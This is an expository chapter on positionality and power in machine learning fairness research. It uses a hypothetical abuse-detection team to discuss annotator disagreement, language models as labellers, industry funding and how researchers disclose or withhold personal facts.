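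Finally, Cambo and Gergle fingerprinted models. They trained simple classifiers on all the ratings and varied a setting that controls how closely a classifier fits its training data. Changing this setting alone moved the classifiers from one cluster towards the other. A team would normally choose the classifiers that best predict the most common rating, but these were positioned where there were few human annotators. Cambo took this as possible evidence that an aggregate label may match nobody's view, but warned that the positions come from a flattened two-dimensional map, which can distort distances. Even so, it follows that a team can't infer a model's position from its annotators alone. An earlier experiment that Cambo and Gergle cite supports this, as some models trained only on women's labels agreed more closely with men's.

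### Comparing a dataset with known groups

Fingerprints can show that annotators differ without showing who they are. For *NLPositionality* (2023), Santy, Liang and colleagues asked people of known backgrounds to relabel existing data. They took 300 short descriptions of behaviour from Social Chemistry, a dataset about what is socially acceptable, and 300 statements from Dynahate, a hate speech dataset. They favoured behaviour likely to divide opinion. Volunteers labelled the items on LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn about themselves. In return, they saw how their answers compared with those of an AI system and of people like them. In all, 1,096 people from 87 countries gave 16,299 labels.

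For each item, Santy and colleagues averaged the answers within a demographic group. They then calculated the correlation between a group's averages and the original dataset's labels using Pearson's r, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relation. They also compared each group's averages with the outputs of several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, in the same way. The table gives some of the results, with people grouped by the country where they had lived longest or by native language. "Confucian" and "African Islamic" are the study's names for groups of countries.

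| Group | Acceptability ratings given | Match with Social Chemistry | Match with GPT-4 on acceptability | Match with Dynahate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| African Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Latin American countries | 281 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Native English speakers | 7,338 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
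| Non-native English speakers | 2,157 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.46 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets and models matched Western, White, college-educated and younger people best, and that non-binary people and non-native English speakers were among those they matched least. The datasets also resembled the people who first labelled them, mostly White women from the United States for one dataset and from Britain for the other. There were exceptions. Delphi, a model built to make moral judgements, matched people from the Baltic countries (0.72) better than those from English-speaking ones (0.61). Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, matched White participants less well than any other ethnic group.

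Some of the differences between groups could be artefacts of their size. People from English-speaking countries gave about 28 ratings for each description of behaviour, and people from Latin America fewer than one. An average of 28 ratings is fairly stable, but a single rating is noisy, and noise lowers a correlation. Let ρ be the correlation between the ratings of two people in the same group, and n the number of ratings in each average. The measured correlation is then roughly

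true correlation × √(nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)),

where the true correlation is the one that an unlimited number of raters would give. Suppose that ρ is 0.5 and that both groups have a true correlation of 0.78 with the dataset. The group with 28 ratings per item would show 0.77 and a group with one would show 0.55, so noise could account for much of the gap between English-speaking and Latin American countries. It explains less of the gap between native and non-native speakers. Non-native speakers gave about seven ratings per item, which on the same assumptions should produce 0.73, and the measured figure was 0.62. That makes the language gap one of the more secure findings.

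Pearson's r also doesn't capture a kind of disagreement that matters a great deal to the abuse team, because it stays the same when you add the same amount to every score. If group B rated every post one point more abusive than group A did, both groups would have the same correlation with the dataset, although they would want very different numbers of posts removed. A team that borrows this method should also report how often each group would judge a post abusive when it is labelled acceptable in the dataset, and the reverse.

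GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its figures are out of date, but the procedure works on any model because it needs only the model's outputs and a few hundred items.

### Asking and observing the people who label

Santy and colleagues say in their positionality statement that their leaning toward quantitative methods led them to assume that positionality can be "characterized, fixed, and quantified". Other researchers have dropped that assumption and studied annotators at work.

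Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025), in *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, interviewed and observed freelancers and employees of outsourcing firms who collect and label images for computer vision. The labels concerned identity, such as demographic categories and clothing. The clients, who write the instructions, expected fast and objective work. Scheuerman and colleagues found that the workers' own perspectives on identity shaped both the images they collected and the labels they gave. Social biases could follow when the instructions did not explicitly address these perspectives. Workers told to label "formal" clothing, for instance, might each have to decide whether a sari or a tracksuit counts.

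People other than annotators also shape such categories. *Products of Positionality* (Scheuerman and Brubaker, 2024) examines tech workers and the identity concepts in computer vision. According to *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026), Scheuerman's research shows that developers' positions become embedded in what they make. The abuse team could have a perfectly mixed group of annotators and still impose its own view by offering them only two labels. Interviews and observation can show that this happens and how, but they don't measure how often it happens or how much it affects a finished model.

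A third approach is to ask annotators about their position while they label, which Arzberger and colleagues call reflexive annotating. In their study of two advertisements, annotators also gave a short reason for each link they made between a passage and their identity. One Black woman connected her judgement of the job advertisement with her gender and her judgement of the skincare advertisement with her ethnicity, a difference that a table of demographics would not show. If the relevant part of a person's position changes from one text to the next, an analysis that sorts people once by a single trait will miss some of the relation between position and judgement.

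A skincare advertisement promised "the flawless fairness you truly deserve". A Black participant wrote that this made her feel good, because she was unhappy with her skin. A White participant took it to mean that she was not pretty enough. Someone predicting their reactions from ethnicity alone might well have expected the opposite.

These explanations are useful, but they do not establish what caused the annotators' reactions. People may not know why they reacted as they did, and a form that asks about identity encourages answers about identity. The categories annotators chose also didn't always match the reasons they wrote. For example, one woman wrote mainly about people on low incomes but selected only "gender".

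Cost is another problem. Participants took 32 minutes on average to judge two texts and were paid £9 an hour, which comes to £2.40 per judgement. At that rate the abuse study's 100,000 labels would cost £240,000. Some of the time went on an introduction that annotators would need only once, so the real cost would be lower, but few teams could afford anything close to £240,000. Arzberger and colleagues suggest keeping the method for high-stakes or contested cases. The abuse team might use it on 100 posts on which its annotators split three to two. The team would have to store the answers carefully, because a few details about a person's background can be enough to identify them.

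### When a language model does the labelling

If the abuse team uses a language model to label the data, the team no longer chooses a mix of annotators. Other people have already made most of the choices about whose judgments the labels reflect: those who collected the model's training text, those who rated its answers during training, and those at the company who decided how the model should behave. The team adds its own instructions in the prompt.

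Running the model five times on each post does not replace five annotators. If the model labels the post with the coded insult "abusive" in 30 per cent of runs, a majority of five runs will label it "abusive" 16 per cent of the time, just as a majority of five people from group A would. With 25 runs, this falls to less than 2 per cent, because repetition only brings out the model's most common answer. High agreement between runs therefore shows that the model is consistent, but is no evidence that group B would accept its labels. Adding models from other companies helps only if they make different errors, which is uncertain when they have learned from much of the same text.

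The team could also prompt the model to answer as a member of group B would. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite research in which a model's own position persisted when a prompt assigned it a persona. The team would have to compare the model's answers with those of actual members of group B before relying on them. If it can recruit enough members for that comparison, it may be able to have them label the most difficult posts.

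Using a language model to label test data can also hide that model's errors. When the abuse team compared methods, a general-purpose language model got 188 of the 4,000 test posts wrong, measured against human labels. If the same model had supplied the test labels from the same prompt, it would have got almost none wrong, and the new classifier would have been marked wrong whenever it disagreed with the language model. The test labels, at least, should come from people whose selection the team can explain.

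A team that uses a model as an annotator can check it the way Santy and colleagues checked GPT-4. For the abuse study, the team would have enough people from each group label each of a few hundred posts, then compare their votes with the model's output. On the post with the coded insult, the label "acceptable" would match 70 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B. A model can match a group's judgments closely on one task and much less closely on another. GPT-4's correlation with residents of English-speaking countries was 0.73 for social acceptability but only 0.42 for hate speech.

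Santy and colleagues tested GPT-4 with one fixed prompt template for each task, but a model's answers can change with the prompt. Murray-Rust and colleagues report that in a 2026 audit by Bućan and colleagues, the framing of the context explained about 90 per cent of the variance in language models' answers to political-compass questions, which map a respondent's political views. If anything similar holds for judgements about abuse, a measured position describes a model and its prompt together, and the team would need to repeat the check whenever it changes either. Murray-Rust and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Ceron and colleagues as evidence that models' political leanings, before any fine-tuning, correspond to the content of their training text.

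### "Bias" or "positionality"

Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that "positionality" is a better word than "bias" for most of what people want to know about language models. A claim of bias requires a standard. When an algorithm scores defendants for a court, the law or a statistical definition can supply one, though people often leave it unstated. When someone asks a language model for a eulogy or a summary of a family quarrel, there is no correct text to compare the output with. Calling the output biased then implies that an unbiased version exists, without describing it. Researchers often leave the term undefined too. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite a review of 189 papers on bias in AI and language models, 82 per cent of which gave no working definition of bias.

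One of their examples comes from earlier work on rules that require people to use their real names online. A company can measure whether its software rejects some groups' names more often than others', and reduce the difference. But somebody had to decide what a real name is, who may judge it, and whether the site needs the rule at all. Those decisions reflect a position, and the rule could be bad even if the site applied it with perfect consistency.

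Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that a language model's text comes from a specific but unacknowledged position, because every actual model depends on a particular collection of text, particular raters and a particular company's specification. They reject two other accounts. Vendors tend to present their models as even-handed tools with no position, which is Haraway's view from nowhere. The writer Neuman has proposed something closer to a view from everywhere, because a model contains representations of many social identities without living as any of them.

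To trace whose judgments a system carries, the researchers go through its layers in order: the world's texts, the selection of a corpus, training and fine-tuning, the standing instructions that a company gives the model, the application around it, and the conversation with a user. At each layer they separate the position of the people who made it, the behaviour those people intended, and the behaviour that resulted. The intended and resulting behaviour can differ. For example, the filter for C4, a large collection of web text, was meant to remove harmful material, but it also removed text in African-American English and text about LGBTQ people.

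The most direct objection to attributing positionality to a model is that a position needs someone to hold it and, on Haraway's account, to be accountable for it. A language model has had no experiences, can't take responsibility for its output, and loses nothing by being wrong. On this view, the term "positionality" wrongly implies that a model can be responsible for its output.

Murray-Rust and colleagues accept that models lack lived experience and fail key requirements for having a position. They defend the word as a way to describe what happens between a model and its users, without implying that the model is a speaker. People read a model's output as if someone had asserted it, and often believe it more than they should. Asking where the output came from gives them a reason to trust it less. The researchers also consider whether it is proper to take a concept that marginalised people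 developed to explain why others disbelieved them and apply it to corporate products. They answer that they use it to study the opposite problem, too much credibility.

This is a reasonable defence of the word as a description, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for the output. A company could speak of "the model's position" as though nobody had chosen it. The abuse team can avoid this by stating its own choices, as in "our labels agree with group A more than group B because we recruited four of our five annotators from A". The team can also keep using "bias" to describe how far the classifier's judgments are from those of the readers the team chose as its standard.

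Few outsiders could state whose judgments a commercial language model carries. Murray-Rust and colleagues observe that statements about who made a system tend to cover people with less power, such as annotators and users, while vendors make general declarations about their values.

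## Examining power: employers, funders and the people studied

Suppose the social media company's contract lets it read the abuse team's papers before submission, delay them for 60 days and remove anything confidential. The team wants to report that the company's keyword filter misclassified 251 of the 4,000 test posts, but the company says this number is confidential. Any four researchers with the same contract would have to leave the number out, whether or not one of them gets threats or trained as a linguist.

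Power in a study like this one is the ability to decide what researchers investigate, how they classify people, and whether anyone builds or uses the result. Critical reflexivity is reflexivity that also asks who has this power, who benefits from the study and who it leaves worse off. Researchers' identities affect how they use their discretion, but their employer and funder largely determine how much of it they have, so recruiting a more varied team is not enough. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) relays the warning that promoting diversity as the solution can obscure imbalances of power built into institutions. For example, a new member who had once lost an account might persuade the abuse team to study wrongful suspensions, but the company would still decide whether to release the records.

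### Seven questions about a study

The table lists seven questions about power, the answers for the abuse study (with more invented details) and a change the team could make in response to each.

| Question | In the abuse study | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem? | The company invited proposals on detecting abuse, not on handling appeals | Ask moderators and suspended users what they would study |
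| Who pays? | The company pays the doctoral student, and the university pays the rest | Find other money for the student |
| Who controls the data and computing? | The company supplied the 400 reported posts and can withdraw them; the university owns the computers | Get written permission to keep a copy for checking results |
| Who can stop publication? | The company can delay papers and remove confidential material | Define "confidential" so that it excludes error rates |
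| Whom does the system classify? | Anyone who posts in English | Report errors separately for different dialects |
| Who can refuse? | The company and the researchers can; annotators can if they give up the pay; the people who wrote the posts cannot | Pay annotators for posts they skip, and delete posts when their writers ask |
| Who gains? | The researchers publish, the company spends less on moderators, and many users see less abuse, but some lose acceptable posts | Report who bears each kind of error |

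The team can change the first four answers most easily before it signs the contract. A company that wants the study may well agree in advance that error rates aren't confidential, but it has less reason to agree after seeing a high one. If the team can't change an answer, it can ask whether researchers with a different funder would have reached the same result and been free to publish it.

The option to refuse is the hardest of these to provide. The team can't easily ask the writers of 20,000 public posts for permission, and an offer to delete posts helps only people who hear about it. Once the company uses the classifier, users who object to it can only leave the platform.

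*Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) proposes that researchers who can't work directly with the people concerned write a "data biography", which records who owns the data, who collected it, and where, when, why and how they did so. In the abuse study, a data biography would show that users had reported all 400 posts in the pilot. If the targets of a coded insult stopped reporting it because the company never acted, that insult would be rare in the sample, and a pilot of any size would miss it.

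### Bias, power and the people who label data

In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) argue that talk of "bias" distracts researchers from questions about power. One of their examples is an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that commercial software for recognising gender misclassified darker-skinned women up to 44 times as often as lighter-skinned men. If the problem is bias in the data, the remedy is to add more pictures of darker-skinned women. Miceli and colleagues ask where those pictures would come from, who would label them and under what conditions. They also ask whether Black people, whom police already watch more closely than others, would be better off if face recognition worked well on them, a question that researchers cannot answer by measuring the software's accuracy.

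Miceli and colleagues make a similar argument about the people who label data. Many researchers treat these workers as a source of bias and look for ways to detect or correct it. According to Miceli and colleagues, this research is often based on the assumptions that each item has a true label, that workers are free enough to depart from it, and that their own judgement makes the data worse. They point out that outsourced data workers usually earn low wages or a fee per item, have little or no legal protection, and work under close surveillance. Managers and clients tell them what counts as a correct answer. Labels that seem to show the workers' prejudice may therefore reflect the client's views.

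This commentary doesn't measure how much of the variation in labels comes from clients and how much from workers. Both matter in the abuse study, where the labels changed with how the team presented the posts and with the mix of annotators. But clients write the instructions, so they decide how much annotators can use their own perspectives. The team could split its annotators in half at random, give each half a different version of the instructions, and compare the difference in labels between the halves with the differences among annotators within each half.

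### Studying up

In 1972 the anthropologist Laura Nader urged her colleagues to "study up", that is, to study elites as well as the poor and colonised people they usually wrote about. *Studying Up* (Barabas, Doyle and colleagues, 2020) applies her idea to research on algorithmic fairness. It focuses on pretrial risk assessment, in which American courts use scores to help decide what happens to defendants awaiting trial. Most research on these scores examines whether they treat different groups of defendants equally. Barabas and colleagues instead directed their questions at the people with authority in the court system. Researchers could, for instance, use much the same method to score judges, predicting from court records which ones will set bail that defendants can't afford.

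Doing this can show that the usual choice of whom to score is only one of several. It can also reveal patterns in officials' conduct that a study of defendants would take as given. It can't show that those officials cause the harm, which would require comparisons as careful as those in any other study. *Beyond Algorithmic Bias* (2021) applies the idea to Google's search-by-image algorithm. Its authors, a Black woman and a white man, also considered how their own race and gender affected their reading of the algorithm's results.

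The abuse team could study up by asking which reports of abuse the company ignores, or how often it reverses its own decisions on appeal. This would be difficult because the company holds the records. Barabas and colleagues discuss the difficulties they met in their own projects. Researchers who study a company also often sign a non-disclosure agreement to get access, and then can't report some of what they learn.

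### What researchers value and whom they study

Individual teams usually choose their problems from those that their field already rewards. To find out what machine learning rewards, Abeba Birhane and five colleagues read 100 highly cited papers published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's leading conferences. They recorded the values expressed in more than 3,500 sentences. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane's doctoral thesis, reports that two people annotated 40 per cent of the papers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) gives the main result from the 2021 version of the study, that 87 per cent of the papers expressed performance as a value. Generalisation, efficiency and novelty were also common.

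A standard measure of performance can hide a decision about whose interests count, as accuracy did with the abuse team's threshold. Birhane and colleagues chose highly cited papers because these both reflect and shape the field, so the percentages may not hold for less cited papers. They also don't show where the values come from. A team might emphasise performance because of its funder, its reviewers or its own interests. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to other parts of computer science but leaves any connection with funding to future work.

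In *WEIRD FAccTs*, Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) examined where the people in fairness research data come from. Of the 416 papers published at the FAccT conference from 2018 to 2022, they analysed the 128 that used data about people whose country they could identify. In 84 per cent of these, every participant came from a Western country, and in 63 per cent every participant came from the United States. An earlier study of the HCI conference CHI had put the Western share at 73 per cent. Septiandri and colleagues also report that Americans made up 93.6 per cent of all participants. That figure depends on counting a dataset again each time another paper used it, so the 1,000 people in a German credit dataset, for example, were counted as 13,000.

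For *(Unfair) Norms in Fairness Research*, Chien, Bergman and colleagues (2024) selected 139 papers from FAccT and a similar conference, AIES, over the same years. All of them used a formal definition of fairness. The United States accounted for 78.0 per cent of the authors' affiliations and 72.6 per cent of the datasets. The labels used for people were left undefined in 89.7 per cent of the papers. Some, for instance, divided people into "young" and "old" without stating the age that separated the two groups.

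Both audits drew on the same FAccT proceedings, so they don't confirm each other as fully as two separate samples would. They also can't show that any particular finding fails outside the United States. But the abuse team has reason to check, since Dynahate's hate speech labels matched English speakers' judgements much better than those of people from several other parts of the world. Affiliations also don't show where researchers come from. *WEIRD FAccTs* has four authors, from Indonesia, Cyprus, Iran and Italy, but a count of affiliations would record all four as British because they worked at a laboratory in Cambridge.

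### Whose harm counts as a safety problem

The newest of these audits, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), examines how researchers divide up harms. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted a paper as AI safety if it dealt with aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. AI ethics covered harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Safety papers grew from 0.5 per cent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers.

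| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Total, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Share of all accepted papers in 2025 | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Rely on automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

Only eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Of the 254 papers across both fields that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Several papers found that safety measures such as toxicity filters or alignment training worked against speakers of African American English, but presented this as an ethics problem.

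Silva and Oduro interpret the results using Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought treats one kind of person, white and middle-class, as representing all of humanity. In their interpretation, harm to that person is seen as catastrophe and harm to Black people as bias. They derived three expectations from Wynter's work, specified which results would contradict them, and found that all three held.

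Some of this follows from Silva and Oduro's definitions. They took their definition of safety from the frameworks that leading AI companies publish, because those frameworks determine which risks make a company act. Their rules then classify most papers on social bias in language models as ethics, which necessarily reduces the number of safety papers about race. They acknowledge this and rely more on measures they consider independent of the classification. The best of these is the language authors used for racial harm, but what researchers call the harm doesn't show that they neglect it. Race-focused ethics papers increased from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, though their share of ethics research stayed about the same.

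A second language model mostly agreed with the first about race and social harm, with kappas of 0.70 to 0.91. It agreed less (0.46) about whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to count, so the totals are less certain. The audit also left out workshops, preprints and company reports. Few of the safety papers were about catastrophe. Only 28 dealt with control, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, while 761 were about interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Silva and Oduro think companies' definitions influence which research gets funded and published. Their counts are consistent with that, but they didn't test it.

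### Company money and industry authors

*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) examines an audit of hiring software that FAccT published in 2021. The software, sold by Pymetrics, scored job applicants by how closely their test answers resembled those of an employer's successful staff. Pymetrics paid the university researchers who worked on the audit, gave them its source code and set the audit's criteria. Four of the audit's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive.

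The main criterion was an American guideline called the four-fifths rule. If 50 per cent of the group with the highest pass rate pass, at least 40 per cent of every other race, sex or ethnic group must pass too. The software met this standard, and Pymetrics then advertised it as "independently audited". But the rule doesn't test whether the scores predict good work, or whether an employer should choose people because they resemble its current staff.

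The auditors disclosed these arrangements in the published paper, but the reviewers, who didn't see the authors' names, may not have known about every arrangement. Young and colleagues accept that a fully independent team might have reached the same conclusion, but they question whether anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed.

That kind of selection can mislead readers even if every study is competent. Suppose a moderation tool works badly, and each study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting this. If a company sponsors five independent studies, the chance that at least one favours the tool is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. If the company can block the unfavourable studies, readers will see only favourable results, and they couldn't tell this from the authors' backgrounds. Young and colleagues cite reviews of clinical trials showing that company-sponsored research favours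 the sponsor more often, partly through selective publication, even though its methods can be rigorous. These reviews make the worry about AI research reasonable, but they don't measure the size of the effect there.

Young and colleagues also describe ties between companies and the conference. At least nine members of FAccT's steering committee listed technology firms as their affiliation, and its sponsors in 2021 included Google DeepMind, Facebook AI, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Young and colleagues, Google tried to censor a paper on the dangers of large language models that Gebru, then its employee, had co-written. FAccT published the paper anyway. Some respondents to a survey by Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) for *Four Years of FAccT* also complained about outsized industry connections. But only 60 of the 918 people contacted replied, and people with complaints may have been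 more likely to answer. Of the 54 who described their politics, none chose conservative or libertarian, so the critics may share assumptions of their own.

The usual reply is that industry authors bring access and knowledge. Outsiders rarely see a company's source code, but the Pymetrics auditors did. People inside a company also know which measurements it uses and which problems its engineers have already tried to fix. Young and colleagues themselves note that many computer scientists consider industry ties important for getting data and having practical influence.

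An affiliation also does not show that anyone distorted a result. *WEIRD FAccTs* has four authors, all of whom worked at Nokia Bell Labs, and *(Unfair) Norms in Fairness Research* has eight, seven of whom worked at Google, yet both papers criticise fairness research. This is only moderate evidence of independence, because neither paper criticises a product of its authors' employer. The evidence would be stronger if a company allowed its staff to publish something that hurt its sales.

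It therefore makes more sense to ask what an employer or funder could control than to discount every paper with an industry author. Positionality statements rarely discuss industry affiliation, and a competing-interest statement may name a funder without giving the terms of the contract. In 2022, FAccT introduced an optional form for authors to state what part an employer, funder or sponsor played at each stage of the research. Young and colleagues answered that theirs had played none. They also disclosed that they knew the founder of a competitor of Pymetrics, which helps readers assess their criticism.

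### Two frameworks for examining power

Under Boyd's QUINTA, researchers ask three questions at each of six stages: design, collection, cleaning, exploration, modelling and interpretation. They ask whom the data include, how their methods might embed or amplify inequality, and how they relate to the data. The wording changes with the stage. During design, they must explain why they are doing the research and what they personally get from it. During cleaning, they ask whom they are silencing and whether they can fix it.

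In her study of #metoo, Boyd kept only English tweets. Answering QUINTA's questions about data cleaning led her to record that the largest group of discarded tweets was in East Asian languages and that she had probably lost Spanish-speaking Americans too, but the tweets remained excluded. Her second network revealed smaller communities, using hashtags such as #metoomuslim and #metoodisabled, but American Indigenous communities were still missing. Boyd warns that QUINTA could become a "fig leaf" if researchers don't engage with it seriously. A team that answered every question but changed nothing would be using it that way.

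Boyd also co-wrote *A Preliminary Framework for Intersectionality in ML Pipelines* (Turcios, Smith and colleagues, 2025), which sets out five guidelines containing 17 specific checks. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in the 1980s to explain how American law failed Black women, who face racism and sexism together. Under the guidelines, researchers should treat identities such as race and gender as connected, consider the inequalities behind gaps in their data, and keep history and social justice in view throughout the paper. They should also examine their own position when they interpret results, and should not merge groups for computational convenience.

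Turcios and colleagues tried the guidelines on three published studies that cite Crenshaw. In their written assessments, a study fully met a check in only one of the 48 cases where the check applied. The study that included a positionality statement fell short on all five guidelines.

One of that study's experiments shows where the framework is open to dispute. The researchers had little data on Black women, so they tested whether a model could learn to make predictions about them from data on white women and Black men. Turcios and colleagues object that this treats Black women's experience as something that can be assembled from other people's. That is a good objection if the aim is to describe those women's lives. But researchers who want to reduce a system's errors about Black women can test whether the other groups' data help, and the study would be marked down under the framework even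 if they did. Another check requires researchers to avoid "rigidly encapsulating individuals to fit into mathematical equations", and it is hard to see how any classifier could pass it.

Both frameworks could still help the abuse team. QUINTA would prompt it to ask whose posts disappear when it keeps only English ones, and the intersectionality framework would discourage it from combining small groups of annotators just to get a larger sample. But neither includes a question about who pays for a study or who can stop its publication, so the team has to read its contract to find that out.

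## What to disclose, what to withhold and how to write it

When the abuse team writes its paper, it has notes on its members' backgrounds, a list of decisions and a contract with the social media company, but readers need only some of this. A fact about the authors belongs in the paper if they can name a decision or an interpretation that it affected. The computer scientists' training belongs because it led the team to plan on showing annotators each post by itself. The statistician's religion can be left out unless someone can say what it changed.

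If a disclosure isn't tied to a named decision, readers have to guess how it matters. Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas (2025) reviewed every positionality statement published at FAccT from 2018 to 2024. In *Disclosure without Engagement*, they worry that readers who learn only an author's identity will use stereotypes to infer the author's views. If the abuse team writes that two of its members are women, some readers will assume that those two wanted a low threshold. In *Performing Rigor*, McDonald and Seberger (2026) make the related proposal that qualitative HCI researchers should trace how they reached their understanding instead of relying on identity disclosure.

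The test depends on what authors notice, so they should apply it to notes they made during the study rather than to later memories. They should also consider what nobody on the team has done. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) discloses that all its researchers have managed annotation projects or labelled research data, but that none has been a crowdworker or a full-time annotator. The ten people they interviewed about annotation also held research roles, so readers can see that the study lacks the views of crowdworkers and full-time annotators.

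### Six kinds of fact

| Kind of fact | Question for the authors | Answer in the abuse study |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline and training | What did we do because our field does it that way? | Planned to show posts without their conversations |
| Theory of change (how the authors expect the work to do good) | Which choice makes sense only if the work helps in the way we expect? | Showed the conversation, expecting a moderator to read it before acting |
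| Relation to the people studied | Did it affect whom we reached, what they told us or how we understood them? | Nobody had ever had a post removed, so the team interviewed eight people who had |
| Place and language | Did it limit the data we could read or the people we recruited? | Collected only English posts |
| Employer and funder | What could they decide, whether or not they did? | The company supplied the pilot's posts and can delay papers |
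| Personal identity and experience | Did it change a judgement that we made ourselves? | The member who gets threats proposed a threshold of 0.2 |

The question about employers and funders is deliberately stricter than the others. It covers what they could have decided, because people are poor judges of whether money has influenced them, and some don't report the money at all. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) examined 227 papers with no declared competing interests and found that 42 per cent had industry ties that their authors could have disclosed.

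Personal identity matters most when authors make judgements on which people differ. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) analysed 44,813 annotation records from a hate speech dataset and found that the verbal cues associated with higher ratings differed with the annotator's race. The paper doesn't treat this difference as a fixed property of any group or person, and it had only two categories, white and people of colour. The finding is still a reason for authors who label posts or write the examples in the instructions to consider their own race, though a much weaker reason for the author who ran the training code.

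The language a team studies is a choice, though it is easily mistaken for a fact about the researchers. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate speech datasets, could not find annotators for African languages on the usual crowdwork platforms, so it trained native speakers. A team that writes "as English speakers, we studied English posts" makes its decision sound unavoidable. Schroeder and colleagues also found such statements, in which authors used identity to excuse their choices of method.

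### Where to put the account

Facts that explain why the researchers chose the problem fit well in the introduction. Facts that affected the design are most useful in the method section, next to the decisions they affected. *The Accessibility Paradox* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision employees at technology companies, puts its statement there. But a statement there takes up space and may reveal to reviewers who wrote the paper. The discussion is a good place for a disagreement about what the results mean.

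Many authors put their whole statement at the end of the paper, as Arzberger and colleagues did. ACM FAccT (2026) allows an optional statement there outside the page limit, and authors can leave it out of the anonymous submission if it might identify them. The conference set no length limit on such sections in accepted papers. But readers form a view of the results before they reach the end, and some may not reach it.

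The abuse team can report the pilot and the three thresholds in the method and results sections, where reviewers can assess them without knowing anything about the team. A short statement at the end can then connect the pilot and thresholds to the people who made the decisions.

### The case for withholding

A fact about a researcher can be relevant and still be too risky to print. Calvin Liang, Sean Munson and Julie Kientz made this case in a 2021 article, included as a chapter in Liang's *Transforming Queer Health Technologies Through Community-Based Systems Design* (2023). They asked 24 HCI researchers about research with marginalised people. One "didn't want to out myself in print forever", but recalled needing publications so badly as a junior researcher that they would have complied with a reviewer's request for a statement and regretted it. Another tells participants about his identity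 but keeps it out of his papers, because a future government might use such records against people like him.

Disclosure also affects how people read a paper, and authors can't predict whether it will help or hurt them. Some of the 24 expected biased readers to dismiss them as too close to the subject. One admitted taking papers more seriously when an author belonged to the group studied, but also thought readers should question such work as hard as any other. Reviewers may also assume that authors who disclose nothing are outsiders, and those authors then have to reveal themselves to correct the mistake.

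Liang and colleagues conclude that individual researchers should make the decision themselves. They suggest that authors consider telling only the reviewers, and that reviewers consider whether an account of the study's ethical decisions would answer their question. The interviews can't show how often disclosure leads to harm, but authors can't take back what they have published, so even a modest risk may be a good reason to leave something out. Olteanu, Ekstrand and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too*, want authors to include positionality statements but agree that these need not contain demographic or other sensitive facts.

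The pressure to disclose appears uneven. In *Thinking through the micro-politics of disclosure/exposure while researching race and gender*, Ménard, Lukate and colleagues (2026) report that women, especially Black and Indigenous women, are asked for fuller statements more often. This is based on eight researchers comparing their experiences, not on a count of reviews. Personal history can also help people get jobs. In *Learning How Much to Say and Troubling Positionality*, Jennifer Burke Reifman (2026) recalls drafting a diversity statement for an application. Although she had teaching, research and administrative work to describe, she found herself writing about her childhood in a poor, rural town.

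Withholding a relevant fact makes research harder for readers to assess. Ménard wrote a book about reciprocity in Sierra Leone and left out that she had spent part of her childhood there, although this affected how people saw her and how open they were with her. She thought the omission was necessary but not entirely satisfactory, which seems right, since the fact plainly passes the relevance test.

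Sometimes more abstract wording is enough. Another member of the group had talked to interviewees about her partner and children, and felt uneasy about publishing this. The others suggested she write that motherhood and marriage were experiences she shared with interviewees, and that this helped to build trust. Readers still learn that she is a married mother, but not how old her children are or who her partner is. The University of Michigan's *Positionality Statements in Brief* offers a vaguer formula, "I have lived experience in …". This protects the author better, but it helps readers only if the author also says what the experience changed.

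### Small groups and co-authors who disagree

Collective wording can hide which author is meant, though only when a paper has more than one. In *Who Puts the "Social" in "Social Computing"?* (2024), for example, "at least one of the authors" identifies as neurodivergent. If one of four authors fits such a description, a reader who knows nothing else has a one-in-four chance of guessing which. But other information can easily narrow the guess. If the abuse team writes that one of its members gets threats, and three of the four later publish a similar paper without that sentence, comparing the author lists gives a strong clue that the fourth is the one threatened. If three co-authors describe themselves in detail and the fourth does not, that difference may also be a clue.

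Annotators can also be identified by what a paper discloses, and they often have less say over the text than its authors do. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) describes five annotators by career stage, age range, region and gender, and gives some of these details separately for tasks that only two people did. In a group that small, colleagues may well recognise someone. The most useful fact for readers is probably that all five are researchers who already knew the literature on hate speech. A team can report that for the group and ask the annotators before printing anything more specific.

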